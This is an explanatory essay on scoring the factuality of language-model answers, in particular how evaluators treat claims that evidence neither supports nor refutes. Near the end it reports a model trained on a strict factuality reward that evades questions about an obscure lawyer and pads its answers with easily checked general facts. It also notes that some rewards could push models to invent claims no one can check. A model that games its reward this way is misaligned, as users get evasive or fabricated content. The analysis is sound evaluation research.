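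The target also favours longer answers where short ones would do. On FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need brief replies, *K* was 4. The evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but Haiku received the higher VeriScore because it made 5.5 claims per answer, compared with GPT-4o's 3.4. Song and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to answer the question directly while Haiku added background, and they doubt that longer answers should always score higher.

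*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects *K* as a "semi-arbitrary constant" because the median does not show how many claims an answer should contain and because recall can exceed 1. VeriScore's formula caps recall at 1, so only the first objection applies to it. The 2025 paper instead reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This avoids choosing a target number of claims, but precision still depends on how the evaluator treats unsettled claims.

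### Answers with no claims to score

Most evaluators score each answer and then average the scores. Under the decided-only rule, this gives a lot of weight to the few decided claims in an answer whose claims are mostly unsettled. Suppose one answer has nine supported claims and one refuted, and another has one supported claim and nine unsettled. Their decided-only scores are 90% and 100%, which average 95%. Pooling the claims gives 10 supported out of 11 decided, or 91%. The strict score is 50% either way, because both answers have ten claims.

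If all of an answer's claims are unsettled, its decided-only score is 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator has to exclude the answer from the average or assign it a number. The strict rule gives such an answer 0%, but the strict score is also undefined when the evaluator extracts no claims.

How an evaluator handles these empty answers can change the score greatly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested FAITH, a training method that taught a model to give very short answers. On instructions that asked for facts, the model's answers contained an average of only 0.1 extracted claims. Precision was 78.1% across the few answers that contained claims, but 10.1% when the evaluation also included answers without claims and scored them zero. The lower figure mostly reflects how many answers had nothing to check.

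On biographies, the same model had the highest precision of any tested, at 37.4%, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer and had the lowest F1@K. Including a target length in the score therefore penalizes a model that produces very little, although the exact target is open to dispute.

### When a filter hides false claims

All these calculations use only the claims that the evaluator checked, so they omit any false claim that the filter discarded, such as the Telford claim in the bridge example.

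Suppose an answer has 100 verifiable claims, and the evidence supports 60, refutes 20 and leaves 20 unsettled. Suppose also that the filter wrongly discards 10 of the refuted claims.

| | All 100 claims | After the filter's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, refuted, unsettled | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 10, 20 |
| Strict score | 60% | 66.7% |
| Decided-only score | 75% | 85.7% |
| True share, if half the unsettled claims are true | 70% | 77.8% |

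Someone who sees only the counts after filtering cannot tell this answer from one that made 90 claims, ten of which were refuted. Knowing *t* would not help, because the formula *T* = *A* + *ut* would correctly give 77.8% as the share of the 90 checked claims that are true, but only 70% of all the claims in the answer are true.

F1@K also rises when the filter discards refuted claims. If *K* is 20, an answer with 12 supported claims, four refuted and four unsettled scores 0.60 under the strict rule. Discarding the four refuted claims raises the score to 24/36, or 0.67. Recall doesn't change, because it depends only on the supported claims.

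Discarding claims raises the strict score if the evidence supports a smaller share of them than of the full set, and lowers it if the share is larger. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used a language model to remove claims that the model judged irrelevant to the prompt. The evidence supported many of these claims, so for methods that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other instructions. Human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals, so removing only the claims that are actually irrelevant would probably lower precision by less.

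The set of checked claims also changes between runs. In the same study, two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The two human annotators also agreed that 24 of the 300 extracted claims they reviewed were not claims. To find false claims that the filter discarded, an evaluator has to go back to the original answer and check the sentences that produced no claims, as well as any checkable details missing from the claims the filter kept.

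## Are unsettled claims mostly true or mostly false?

The verdicts alone do not reveal *t*, the truth rate of unsettled claims, and researchers disagree about whether it is high or low. Saeed and Razniewski think it is high. They say that outside the subjects all three of their models chose to write about, the models "remain right about what they assert", but evidence confirms less of it. Their main reason is that the decided-only score fell by at most 1.1 percentage points between the shared subjects and each model's own, while the strict score fell by up to 14.6. If GPT-5-mini's unsettled claims are true as often as its decided ones, its *t* is about 97%.

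Nobody can refute a claim that can't be checked, so a low share of refuted claims is good evidence of accuracy only if the source used for checking would have exposed the errors.

### How many false claims a low refuted share can hide

Let *d* be the chance that the knowledge source contradicts a claim if the claim is false. If *d* is 10%, then for every refuted claim there are nine false ones that stay unsettled. In general there are (1 − *d*)/*d* of them. With *R* refuted and *U* unsettled claims, and assuming that every verdict is correct,

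$$t=1-\frac{R}{U}\cdot\frac{1-d}{d}$$

The table gives *t* for three sets of claims. The first set comes from the LLMpedia articles six links away from Vannevar Bush, where checking against Wikipedia refuted 1% of the claims and left 43% unsettled. The other two sets, VeriScore's 320 claims and JSFactCheckBench, are hand-labelled.

| Chance that the source contradicts a false claim (*d*) | False claims left unsettled for each one refuted | *t*, LLMpedia | *t*, VeriScore's claims | *t*, JSFactCheckBench |
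|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| 50% | 1 | 98% | 93% | 55% |
| 20% | 4 | 91% | 73% | Impossible |
| 10% | 9 | 79% | 40% | Impossible |
| 5% | 19 | 56% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2.5% | 39 | 9% | Impossible | Impossible |

A value of *d* is impossible if it implies more false unsettled claims than there are unsettled claims in total. The LLMpedia verdicts are equally consistent with a *t* of 98% and a *t* of 9%, so the low share of refuted claims cannot show that the models are still right.

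The size of *d* depends on the type of claim. If a model gives the wrong founding year for a school, any page with the right year contradicts it. LLMpedia's instructions to the judge include the example claim that the Bauhaus, a German art school, influenced a curriculum. Almost nothing could contradict that claim, because pages rarely list what did not influence a curriculum. The instructions also list "fabricated entity" as a reason for refuting a claim, but an encyclopedia seldom records that a person does not exist.

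*d* probably also falls as subjects become more obscure. If it fell from 20% at two links from Bush to 5% at six, the share of claims that are false would rise from 5.5% to 20%, even though the refuted share is about 1% at both distances. The decided claims show a slight sign of such a rise. Averaged over articles, the share of decided claims that were refuted grew from 1.3% to 3.5%, though the second figure comes from only 102 articles.

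Saeed and Razniewski's human check does not show whether unsettled claims are mostly true or mostly false, because their expert assessed only whether each verdict followed from the evidence. The expert could agree that the evidence was insufficient without knowing whether the claim was true.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a theoretical reason to expect false claims about obscure things. They prove a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule the way they can work out that 17 is less than 252,395. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

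The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a fifth of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other training document. By a standard statistical estimate, the Good-Turing estimate, about a fifth of new documents will then contain a fact that was missing from the training data. Facts seen once only just made it into the sample, so many similar facts must have just missed it.
2. A calibrated model makes statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it learned from. Roughly a fifth of its statements must therefore be ones that it never saw in training.
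3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and plausible false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that fifth will be false.

With *n* training documents, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

$$\text{false share}\ \ge\ \text{once-only share}-\text{miscalibration}-300\cdot\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the once-only share is 20%, *n* is a million and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, at least 19.3% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements of this kind are false.

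The result needs several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change. They contain no errors and at most one arbitrary fact each.
- False possibilities greatly outnumber facts.
- Once the model has seen the training data, every unseen possibility is equally likely to be true. A looser version of the theorem allows limited differences.
- The model is close to calibrated and writes without a prompt.

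The theorem assumes error-free training data, and mistakes in real data would probably add further falsehoods. The calibration assumption limits the theorem more, because it fits models fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Further training tends to reduce both falsehoods and calibration. The theorem therefore sets no firm lower limit on falsehoods from a finished product such as GPT-5-mini, and Kalai and Vempala stress that they have not shown hallucination to be inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause falsehoods about facts that appear several times in the training data.

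The second assumption rules out some natural examples. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term in the formula alone subtracts 82 percentage points, which makes the limit useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cover this case with a different argument. Any model that generates statements can also classify them, by accepting those it gives a probability above some threshold. They show that its rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of classification errors, with a correction of less than one percentage point for birthdays. A model cannot classify birthdays it never saw, so it will also generate wrong ones. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there only once.

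Their version also covers prompts and models that can answer "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing after later training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a version of which also generated LLMpedia articles, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A judge without a page stating his birthday would have left all three unsettled, even though at least two had to be false because a person has only one birthday.

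Facts that appear once in the training data often appear in few texts anywhere, so a judge is likely to find nothing on them. The falsehoods that the theorem predicts should therefore be concentrated among the unsettled claims. Most unsettled claims could still be true, however. Suppose that 20% of LLMpedia's claims at six links from Bush are false, and that all the false ones are unsettled. Then 20 of every 43 unsettled claims are false, and *t* is still 53%.

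### What a source's silence shows

A source is silent on a claim if it neither states nor contradicts it. How much this silence says about the claim depends on two more quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true before anyone looks at the source, and *c* the chance that the source states the claim if it is true. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

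Suppose 80 of 100 claims about a famous subject are true. If the source states 95% of the true claims and contradicts half of the false ones, it leaves four true claims and ten false ones unsettled, so only 29% of the unsettled claims are true. The table compares this with two obscure subjects. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Subject | True before looking (*p*) | Source states a true claim (*c*) | Source contradicts a false claim (*d*) | True given silence |
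|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 95% | 50% | 29% |
| Obscure, accurate model | 80% | 20% | 10% | 78% |
| Obscure, inaccurate model | 40% | 20% | 10% | 37% |

If the source omits a claim about the famous subject, that is strong evidence against the claim. For the obscure subjects it is weak evidence, because the source would probably have omitted the claim even if it were true. The omission lowers the chance that the claim is true only from 80% to 78%, or from 40% to 37%. Whether most unsettled claims about obscure subjects are true therefore depends almost entirely on the model's initial accuracy, *p*. Saeed and Razniewski's optimism amounts to assuming a high *p*, but the theorem gives a reason to expect a lower one where facts are rare in the training data.

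Finding no evidence either way makes a claim less likely to be true only if *c* is larger than *d*. For claims that something has not happened, *d* is usually larger, because newspapers report events much more often than non-events. If *p* is 80%, *c* is 10% and *d* is 90%, finding no evidence raises the chance that the claim is true to 97%. This fits the rule in JSFactCheckBench that annotators marked such claims as supported if no page mentioned the event.

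### When may a judge treat silence as refutation?

Different evaluators give their judges conflicting instructions about claims that the evidence doesn't address. LLMpedia forbids its judge from treating missing evidence as refutation. Saeed and Razniewski argue that without this rule, a judge would count gaps in the evidence as factual errors and inflate the share of false claims.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* allows the judge to answer *refute* when "a thorough search yields no evidence that substantiates the claim". This resembles a significance test, where the default is not to accept the claim. If a thorough search found nothing on Agnes Dallow, the claim about her accounts would count as refuted under this rule but unsettled under LLMpedia's.

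The scientific rule makes sense where researchers would have published the evidence for a true claim and the search would have found it. Suppose that 56% of claims are true, as in this study's dataset, and that the evidence contradicts 30% of the false ones. If a thorough search finds support for 90% of the true claims, a claim with no evidence either way has a 15% chance of being true. If a shallow search finds support for only half of them, the chance is 48%, and a judge that rejects such claims would be wrong almost half the time.

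This went badly wrong in the study's nuclear physics test, which used 85 claims, each stating that a particular atomic nucleus has a long-lived excited state with a given half-life. According to an expert database, 77 of these states are established and eight do not exist. FIRE, a checker that keeps searching until its language model is confident, agreed with the database on 8% of the claims and abstained on 12%, so it was wrong on about 68. Even if it accepted all eight false claims, it must have rejected about 60 true ones.

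The study's own system used the same verdict definitions and a similar search budget, but it extracted relevant facts from papers, using the full text where available. It agreed with the database on 52% of the claims, abstained on 36%, and disagreed on about 12%. The thoroughness of a search thus depends on what the system reads as well as how often it searches.

FActScore's annotators had no separate label for claims that Wikipedia did not cover, so they marked them *Not-supported*. When Min and colleagues later analysed a sample of PerplexityAI's errors, they classed some as "page-level contradiction", often because Wikipedia should have mentioned the fact if it were true. Two examples are the claims that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan donated to charities. Wikipedia's silence is stronger evidence against the first claim than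 against the second.

Suppose a claimed film role and a claimed donation each start with a 70% chance of being true, and Wikipedia would contradict either one only 5% of the time if it were false. If Wikipedia would mention a true film role 90% of the time, finding neither a mention nor a contradiction lowers the chance that the role is real to 20%. If it would mention a true donation 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance that the donation is real only to 69%. An evaluator that treats both claims the same way would therefore misjudge one of them.

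The score also depends on whether page-level contradictions count as refuted. Wikipedia supported 64.9% of PerplexityAI's output and did not support 11.1%. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims, 13 were contradicted directly and seven at page level. If the same proportions hold for all the unsupported claims, the decided-only score is about 93% when only direct contradictions count as refuted, and 90% when page-level ones do too.

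A claim can also seem unsupported because the judge checked the wrong page. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Annotators rejected this because Arbore's page did not mention it, but the newspaper's page names him. Min and colleagues counted the rejection as an annotation error. The automated FActScore, which takes its passages from the person's page, could easily make the same error.

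### Direct checks of unsettled claims

The most direct way to estimate *t* is to look for better evidence on claims that one source did not settle. Three small follow-ups give very different results.

| Claims followed up | Where people or programs looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 *Not-supported* claims by an early ChatGPT about rare or very rare people (Min and colleagues) | The whole web | 3 supported |
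| 15 inconclusive claims from VeriScore's data (Song and colleagues) | Full web pages and further searches | 1 confirmed, 1 weakly contradicted |
| 6 unsettled claims from GPT-5-mini's article on a computational linguistics conference (Saeed and Razniewski) | Trusted web pages | 5 supported |

The last row comes from a single article about a well-documented event, so it mostly shows that Wikipedia can omit details that other sites contain. The other two rows suggest that *t* is low but cannot establish it.

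Min and colleagues' result of 3 in 30 is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. This interval may be too narrow because it treats the claims as independent. If ChatGPT confused a little-known person with someone else, several claims about that person would be false for the same reason.

The sample probably also included claims that Wikipedia contradicted, since *Not-supported* covers those too. If direct contradictions were as common as in the PerplexityAI sample, only about 17 of the claims were unsettled, and three of 17 is 18%, with an interval of 4% to 43%. Contradictions were probably less common for people this obscure, since their pages contain less that could contradict a claim.

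A larger problem is that the web can also lack evidence for true claims. Min and colleagues found online support for three claims, but some of the other 27 may also be true. If their search would find support for half of all true claims, about six of the 30 were true, and *t* is about 20%. If it would find support for only a fifth, about 15 were true, and *t* is about 50%.

The 2023 ChatGPT was so inaccurate about obscure people that its unsettled claims about them were probably more often false than true. That result does not carry over to GPT-5-mini, whose *p* may be much higher. The published verdicts don't establish whether its unsettled claims about obscure subjects are mostly true or mostly false.

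Saeed and Razniewski ran their evaluation between January and March 2026, and note that later changes to Wikipedia and the web may make it possible to support or refute some claims that were unsettled then. Rechecking the same claims in a few years would give a better estimate of *t*, though only for subjects that somebody had chosen to write about. The recheck would need to exclude pages that draw on LLMpedia, because its articles are public and a later website could copy a false claim from one of them and appear to confirm it.

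## What should an evaluator report instead of a single score?

An evaluator should at least publish the shares of supported, refuted and unsettled claims, because readers can calculate both the strict and the decided-only score from them. If people can also check a sample of the unsettled claims, the evaluator can estimate the share of all claims that are true. A range or a partial weight needs no extra checking, but the range can be very wide and the weight is an assumption.

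VeriScore's hand-labelled claims show how the options differ. They have *A* = 55% and *u* = 42%, and the remaining 3% were refuted. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical large benchmark with the same shares, where people checked 100 randomly chosen unsettled claims and found 40 of them true.

| What the evaluator reports | Result | What it assumes about unsettled claims |
|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 55% | None are true |
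| Decided-only score | 95% | They are true as often as the decided claims |
| Three rates | 55% supported, 3% refuted, 42% unsettled | Nothing |
| Range from *A* to *A* + *u* | 55% to 97% | Nothing |
| Half credit for unsettled claims | 76% | Half are true |
| Estimate from an audited sample | 72%, plus or minus 4 points | The sample represents the rest |

Every row takes the supported and refuted verdicts as correct.

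Each single score has the form *A* + *uw*, where *w* is the credit for an unsettled claim. This credit is 0 in the strict score, 0.5 in the half-credit score, and *D* in the decided-only score, because *D* = *A* + *uD*. Dropping unsettled claims therefore has the same effect here as counting each one as 95% of a true claim. With these numbers, half credit limits the possible error to 21 points in either direction, whereas the strict score can be 42 points too low and the decided-only score 40 points too high.

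### Three rates and a range

The bottom of the range is the strict score, and the top is 100% minus the refuted share. The verdicts alone do not justify a narrower range for VeriScore's claims, though the range is so wide that it may seem useless. JSFactCheckBench has almost the same strict score but a narrower range, from 53% to 86%, because its annotators settled more claims and refuted many more of them.

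Separate rates can also show whether a comparison between two systems depends on the unsettled claims. Saeed and Razniewski compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI. They took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers and checked GPT-5-mini's and Grokipedia's articles on them against Wikipedia.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% |
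| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unsettled | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Range | 86.0% to 99.2% | 79.1% to 98.2% |

The ranges overlap, so Grokipedia could be more accurate than LLMpedia. But if the same share of unsettled claims is true in both, LLMpedia is more accurate, whatever that share is. To match it, Grokipedia would need a clearly higher share, such as 80% against LLMpedia's 60%. That could happen if, as Saeed and Razniewski suspect, Grokipedia's articles draw on retrieved text, since details copied from real web pages might be true more often than details recalled from memory.

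An evaluator should publish the unsettled share for each answer as well as the average, because an average can hide large differences between answers. LLMpedia's unsettled share in this test has a mean of 13.3% and a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Since no article can have less than 0%, a spread that large means most articles had few unsettled claims and a minority had a great many. A reader of one article would want to know which group it belongs to.

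Some claims remain unsettled because the judge could not open the cited page, as in the study of African companies. The evaluator should report the share of these claims separately.

### FactBench's half weight

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a partial weight in FactBench's hallucination score, for which lower is better:

$$H=\frac{\text{unsupported}+0.5\times\text{undecidable}}{\sqrt{\text{verifiable units}}}$$

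VERIFY labels a unit *unsupported* if it finds convincing evidence against the unit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give undecidable units a lower weight because some may be accurate but lack context, rest on outdated information or concern things a current web search cannot confirm.

They chose 0.5 after checking undecidable units by hand. Two annotators judged 570 such units from 100 answers, 25 from each of four models, and agreed on 85.5% of the units. On average across the models, 57% of the units were factual.

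This follow-up covers many more unsettled claims than the checks of 6 to 30 claims described earlier, and it gives a *t* slightly above one half for answers to FactBench's questions. At that value, dropping the undecidable units would be more accurate than counting them as errors. The result is still approximate, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not report how they chose the 100 answers or what evidence the annotators used. They also list only two outcomes, *factual* and *not factual*, so the 43% may include true units that the annotators could not confirm.

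A single weight also hides differences between models. Annotators found that 68% of undecidable units were factual for GPT-4o, 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 52% for the smaller Llama 3.1 and 51% for the larger one. The formula counts 50 errors per 100 undecidable units for every model. The annotators found about 49 for the larger Llama but only 32 for GPT-4o, so the formula is close for Llama but overstates GPT-4o's errors.

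The square root in the formula makes *H* depend on the length of the answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted a long list of correct statements to dilute errors less than it does in an ordinary proportion. An answer with 25 units, five of them unsupported, has an *H* of 5/5 = 1. An answer with 100 units, ten of them unsupported, also has an *H* of 10/10 = 1, although its error rate is half as high. At the same error rate, an answer four times as long has twice the *H*. *H* can also exceed 1, so it is not a proportion. With the shares from the first table, an answer of 100 units would have an *H* of (3 + 21)/10 = 2.4. Converting *H* into a share of true claims requires knowing the number of units.

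This matters less for *H*'s original purpose, which was to choose prompts that often lead models into error. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored about 4,200 candidate prompts and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, in fixed proportions for each difficulty level. Because of the square root, this procedure favours prompts that get long answers. The square root may also explain some of the differences between models on FactBench's leaderboard, which lists *H* beside the strict score. On moderate prompts, the larger Llama has a slightly worse strict score than the smaller one (75.1% against 75.8%) but a slightly better *H* (0.70 against 0.71). The larger model has fewer unsupported units and more undecidable ones, which *H* penalises less.

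The published comparison with human ratings covers VERIFY's labels, not *H*. On 160 answers from four models, VERIFY's results for each answer correlated more closely with human labels than those of FActScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT, although Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate on individual units. This supports VERIFY's way of checking, but the comparison did not test the square root and could not test the weight of 0.5. The annotators used one label, *Other*, both for units that the evidence refuted and for units they could not determine, so their ratings cannot be used to estimate how much worse one is than the other.

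### Estimating the true share from a sample

An audit replaces the assumed weight with a measured one. If *t̂* is the share of sampled unsettled claims that turn out to be true, the estimate is

$$\hat T=A+u\hat t=0.55+0.42\times0.40\approx0.72$$

With *m* claims in the sample, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\,u\sqrt{\frac{\hat t(1-\hat t)}{m}}=1.96\times0.42\times\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx0.04$$

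The estimate is therefore 72%, plus or minus 4 points. This margin treats *A* and *u* as fixed, which is reasonable for a benchmark with tens of thousands of claims. If *A* and *u* came from a random sample of 320 claims, the margin would be about 5 points.

Auditing only the unsettled claims is efficient because the formula multiplies the sampling error by *u*. If the evaluator instead spread the same 100 checks over all the claims and ignored the judge's verdicts, the margin would be about 9 points. To halve the 4-point margin, the evaluator would need to check about 400 unsettled claims. At JSFactCheckBench's price of about $7.50 per claim, 100 checks would cost $750 and 400 would cost $3,000.

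The calculation requires a random sample. If auditors choose claims that look easy to check, they will probably select well-documented subjects, and the result won't apply to people like Agnes Dallow. Each model also needs its own sample. The annotators found 68% for GPT-4o, so using FactBench's average of 57% would make the estimate almost 5 points too low when *u* is 42%. The sample should draw on many answers, because one misunderstanding can make several claims in the same answer false.

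The auditors also need better evidence than the judge had. Otherwise they will mostly confirm that the claims are unsettled, as Song and colleagues did for 13 of the 15 inconclusive claims they followed up. Even the one contradiction they found was doubtful. The claim was that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges, and an article contradicted it only if "as it discharges" meant the start of the process.

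If all 13 unsettled claims were false, *t̂* would be 1/15, and if all were true, it would be 14/15. Applied to VeriScore's shares, these limits put the share of true claims between 58% and 94%, hardly narrower than the original range of 55% to 97%, even before allowing for the small sample. An audit should therefore report how many claims it failed to settle. If the 100 checks in the earlier example had found 40 claims true, 35 false and 25 unsettled, the estimate would be a range from 72% to 82%, with sampling error on top. Reporting only 72% would treat the 25 unsettled claims as false.

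Better evidence could come from local archives, specialist databases, paid sources or an expert who knows where to look. For some claims no such evidence exists, so they will stay in the range however much the evaluator spends.

The sample should also include some claims judged supported or refuted, since the cardiology audit found that about half of the refuted claims were not errors. Only 3% of claims here were refuted, so correcting those verdicts would hardly change the estimate, but if even 3% of the 55% judged supported were false, it would fall by almost two points. Auditors should not see the judge's verdicts.

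### Can judges apply a third verdict reliably?

Separate rates are only informative if judges can distinguish refuted claims from unsettled ones. Some evidence suggests that offering a third verdict makes judges worse. When Song and colleagues tested four judges, three matched the annotators better with two verdicts than with three. The table gives the F1 scores (1 is a perfect match), which Song and colleagues calculated after merging *contradicted* and *inconclusive*.

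| Judge | Supported, two verdicts | Supported, three verdicts | Unsupported, two verdicts | Unsupported, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.686 | 0.680 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4 | 0.829 | 0.812 | 0.696 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.649 | 0.731 |

Adding the third verdict hurt Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, while GPT-4o improved on both. These models are now old, and the results don't show whether any of them could tell a contradicted claim from an inconclusive one, because the two verdicts were merged before scoring. The data also included only nine contradicted claims, too few to test this well.

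The distinction can be difficult even with the evidence in view. An example in VeriScore's prompt is the claim that Vikings used their longships to transport livestock. The accompanying search result describes Vikings moving horses in boats very similar to longships but with flat flooring, and the prompt gives *contradicted* as the correct answer. A stricter reader could say that this result describes another kind of boat, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about longships.

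VERIFY's labels can be similarly inconsistent. A model described "Prompt Engineering" as a platform that supports testing with models from Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. VERIFY refuted the claim that it is a platform, since prompt engineering is a method of writing instructions for language models, but labelled the claim about supported models *undecidable*. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues defend this label by arguing that people can apply the method to any model. But the original answer was describing the features of a platform that does not exist, so *unsupported* would also have been reasonable.

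Saeed and Razniewski's human check partly addresses these doubts. One expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the *supported* verdicts, 27 of the *refuted* ones and 31 of the *insufficient* ones. A judge that used *insufficient* carelessly would probably have done worse on those verdicts. In a second sample, based on web pages, agreement on *refuted* verdicts was lower still, at seven out of ten.

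The expert saw the judge's verdict and worked from the same evidence. The check is also small, so agreement on 31 out of 33 claims is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 80% to 99%. Refuted claims are so rare in LLMpedia that even a low error rate on unsettled claims can change the refuted share substantially. In the random sample of articles, 30.5% of claims were unsettled and 1.2% refuted. If 2 in 33 of the unsettled claims were really refuted, the refuted share would rise to about 3%, more than double the published figure.

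Some of the published numbers also conflict. If the expert agreed with 27 *refuted* verdicts, they must have considered at least 27 claims refuted, but the reported total is 24. The reported agreement on the ten *supported* verdicts based on web pages is 93.3%, which is impossible with ten claims. These inconsistencies do not overturn the result, but they are a reason to treat it as preliminary.

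If the third verdict is unreliable, an evaluator should still report it and measure the judge's errors. Readers can merge separately published rates themselves, but they can't recover those rates from a merged figure. An evaluator could also publish a table of how often human annotators changed each verdict to each of the others, so that readers can judge whether the refuted share is precise enough for their purpose.

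### What each rule rewards

Developers who train a model on a factuality score need a single number, so they must choose how much weight to give unverifiable claims. Rajendhran and colleagues propose using VeriFastScore to produce such rewards. Its *unsupported* label would make them strict, because it groups unverifiable claims with false ones.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta trained a small Llama model using VeriScore's verdicts. The factual part of the reward is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* is the number of all extracted claims. Under this strict reward, an answer with 20 supported and four unsettled claims earns 20/25 = 0.80. Deleting the four unsettled claims raises this to 20/21 = 0.95, even if all four are true.

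When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well because general facts are easy to confirm, while facts about one lawyer may not be. This is one example, but averages over six benchmarks fit the pattern. Training with the factual reward alone raised supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer and cut unsupported ones from 22.1 to 10.1, yet a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

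This figure rose to 54.4% with an added reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's. The added reward discourages the trained model from changing the subject, but a true detail that the search cannot confirm still lowers the factual part of the reward. The results do not show how many of the lost claims were true, because one label covers both refuted and unsettled claims. Many may have been unsettled rather than refuted, as most unsupported claims were in VeriScore's hand-labelled set.

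The penalty can also fall on supported claims. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, train models on whole sentences and treat a sentence as desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. Suppose a model writes in one sentence that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and that Agnes Dallow kept the accounts of the builders' sick fund. If Wikipedia supports only the date, the whole sentence counts as undesirable, and training discourages the correct date along with the obscure detail. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2021, so a sentence about a later event would probably count as undesirable too.

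Huang and Chen also score whole answers, accepting those whose F1@100 exceeds 0.75. They calculate recall from all of an answer's claims, including unsupported ones. An answer with 100 claims, 61 of them supported, therefore passes with 0.76, while one with 50 claims, all supported, fails with 0.67. This rule encourages longer answers even when the added length brings in many unconfirmed details, which the rule for sentences discourages.

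A reward that leaves out unsettled claims would stop penalizing true but obscure details, but it would also stop penalizing falsehoods that the judge cannot check. If a model invents a bookkeeper for the Forth Bridge, the judge will find no page that contradicts it, so the invention brings no penalty. If the reward also includes a bonus for detail, and that bonus counts unsettled claims, training would encourage the model to invent more.

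When unsettled claims get half credit in an ordinary proportion, each extra one raises a score below 50% and lowers one above 50%, so weak models gain by adding claims that nobody can check. FactBench's *H* avoids this because an extra undecidable unit always makes the score worse.

A developer could instead use the audited share *t̂* as the weight, but training changes which claims a model makes. If 40% of the unsettled claims were true before training, the reward would still give 0.4 for each unsettled claim after the model had begun to invent them. The developer would therefore have to keep repeating the audit during training.
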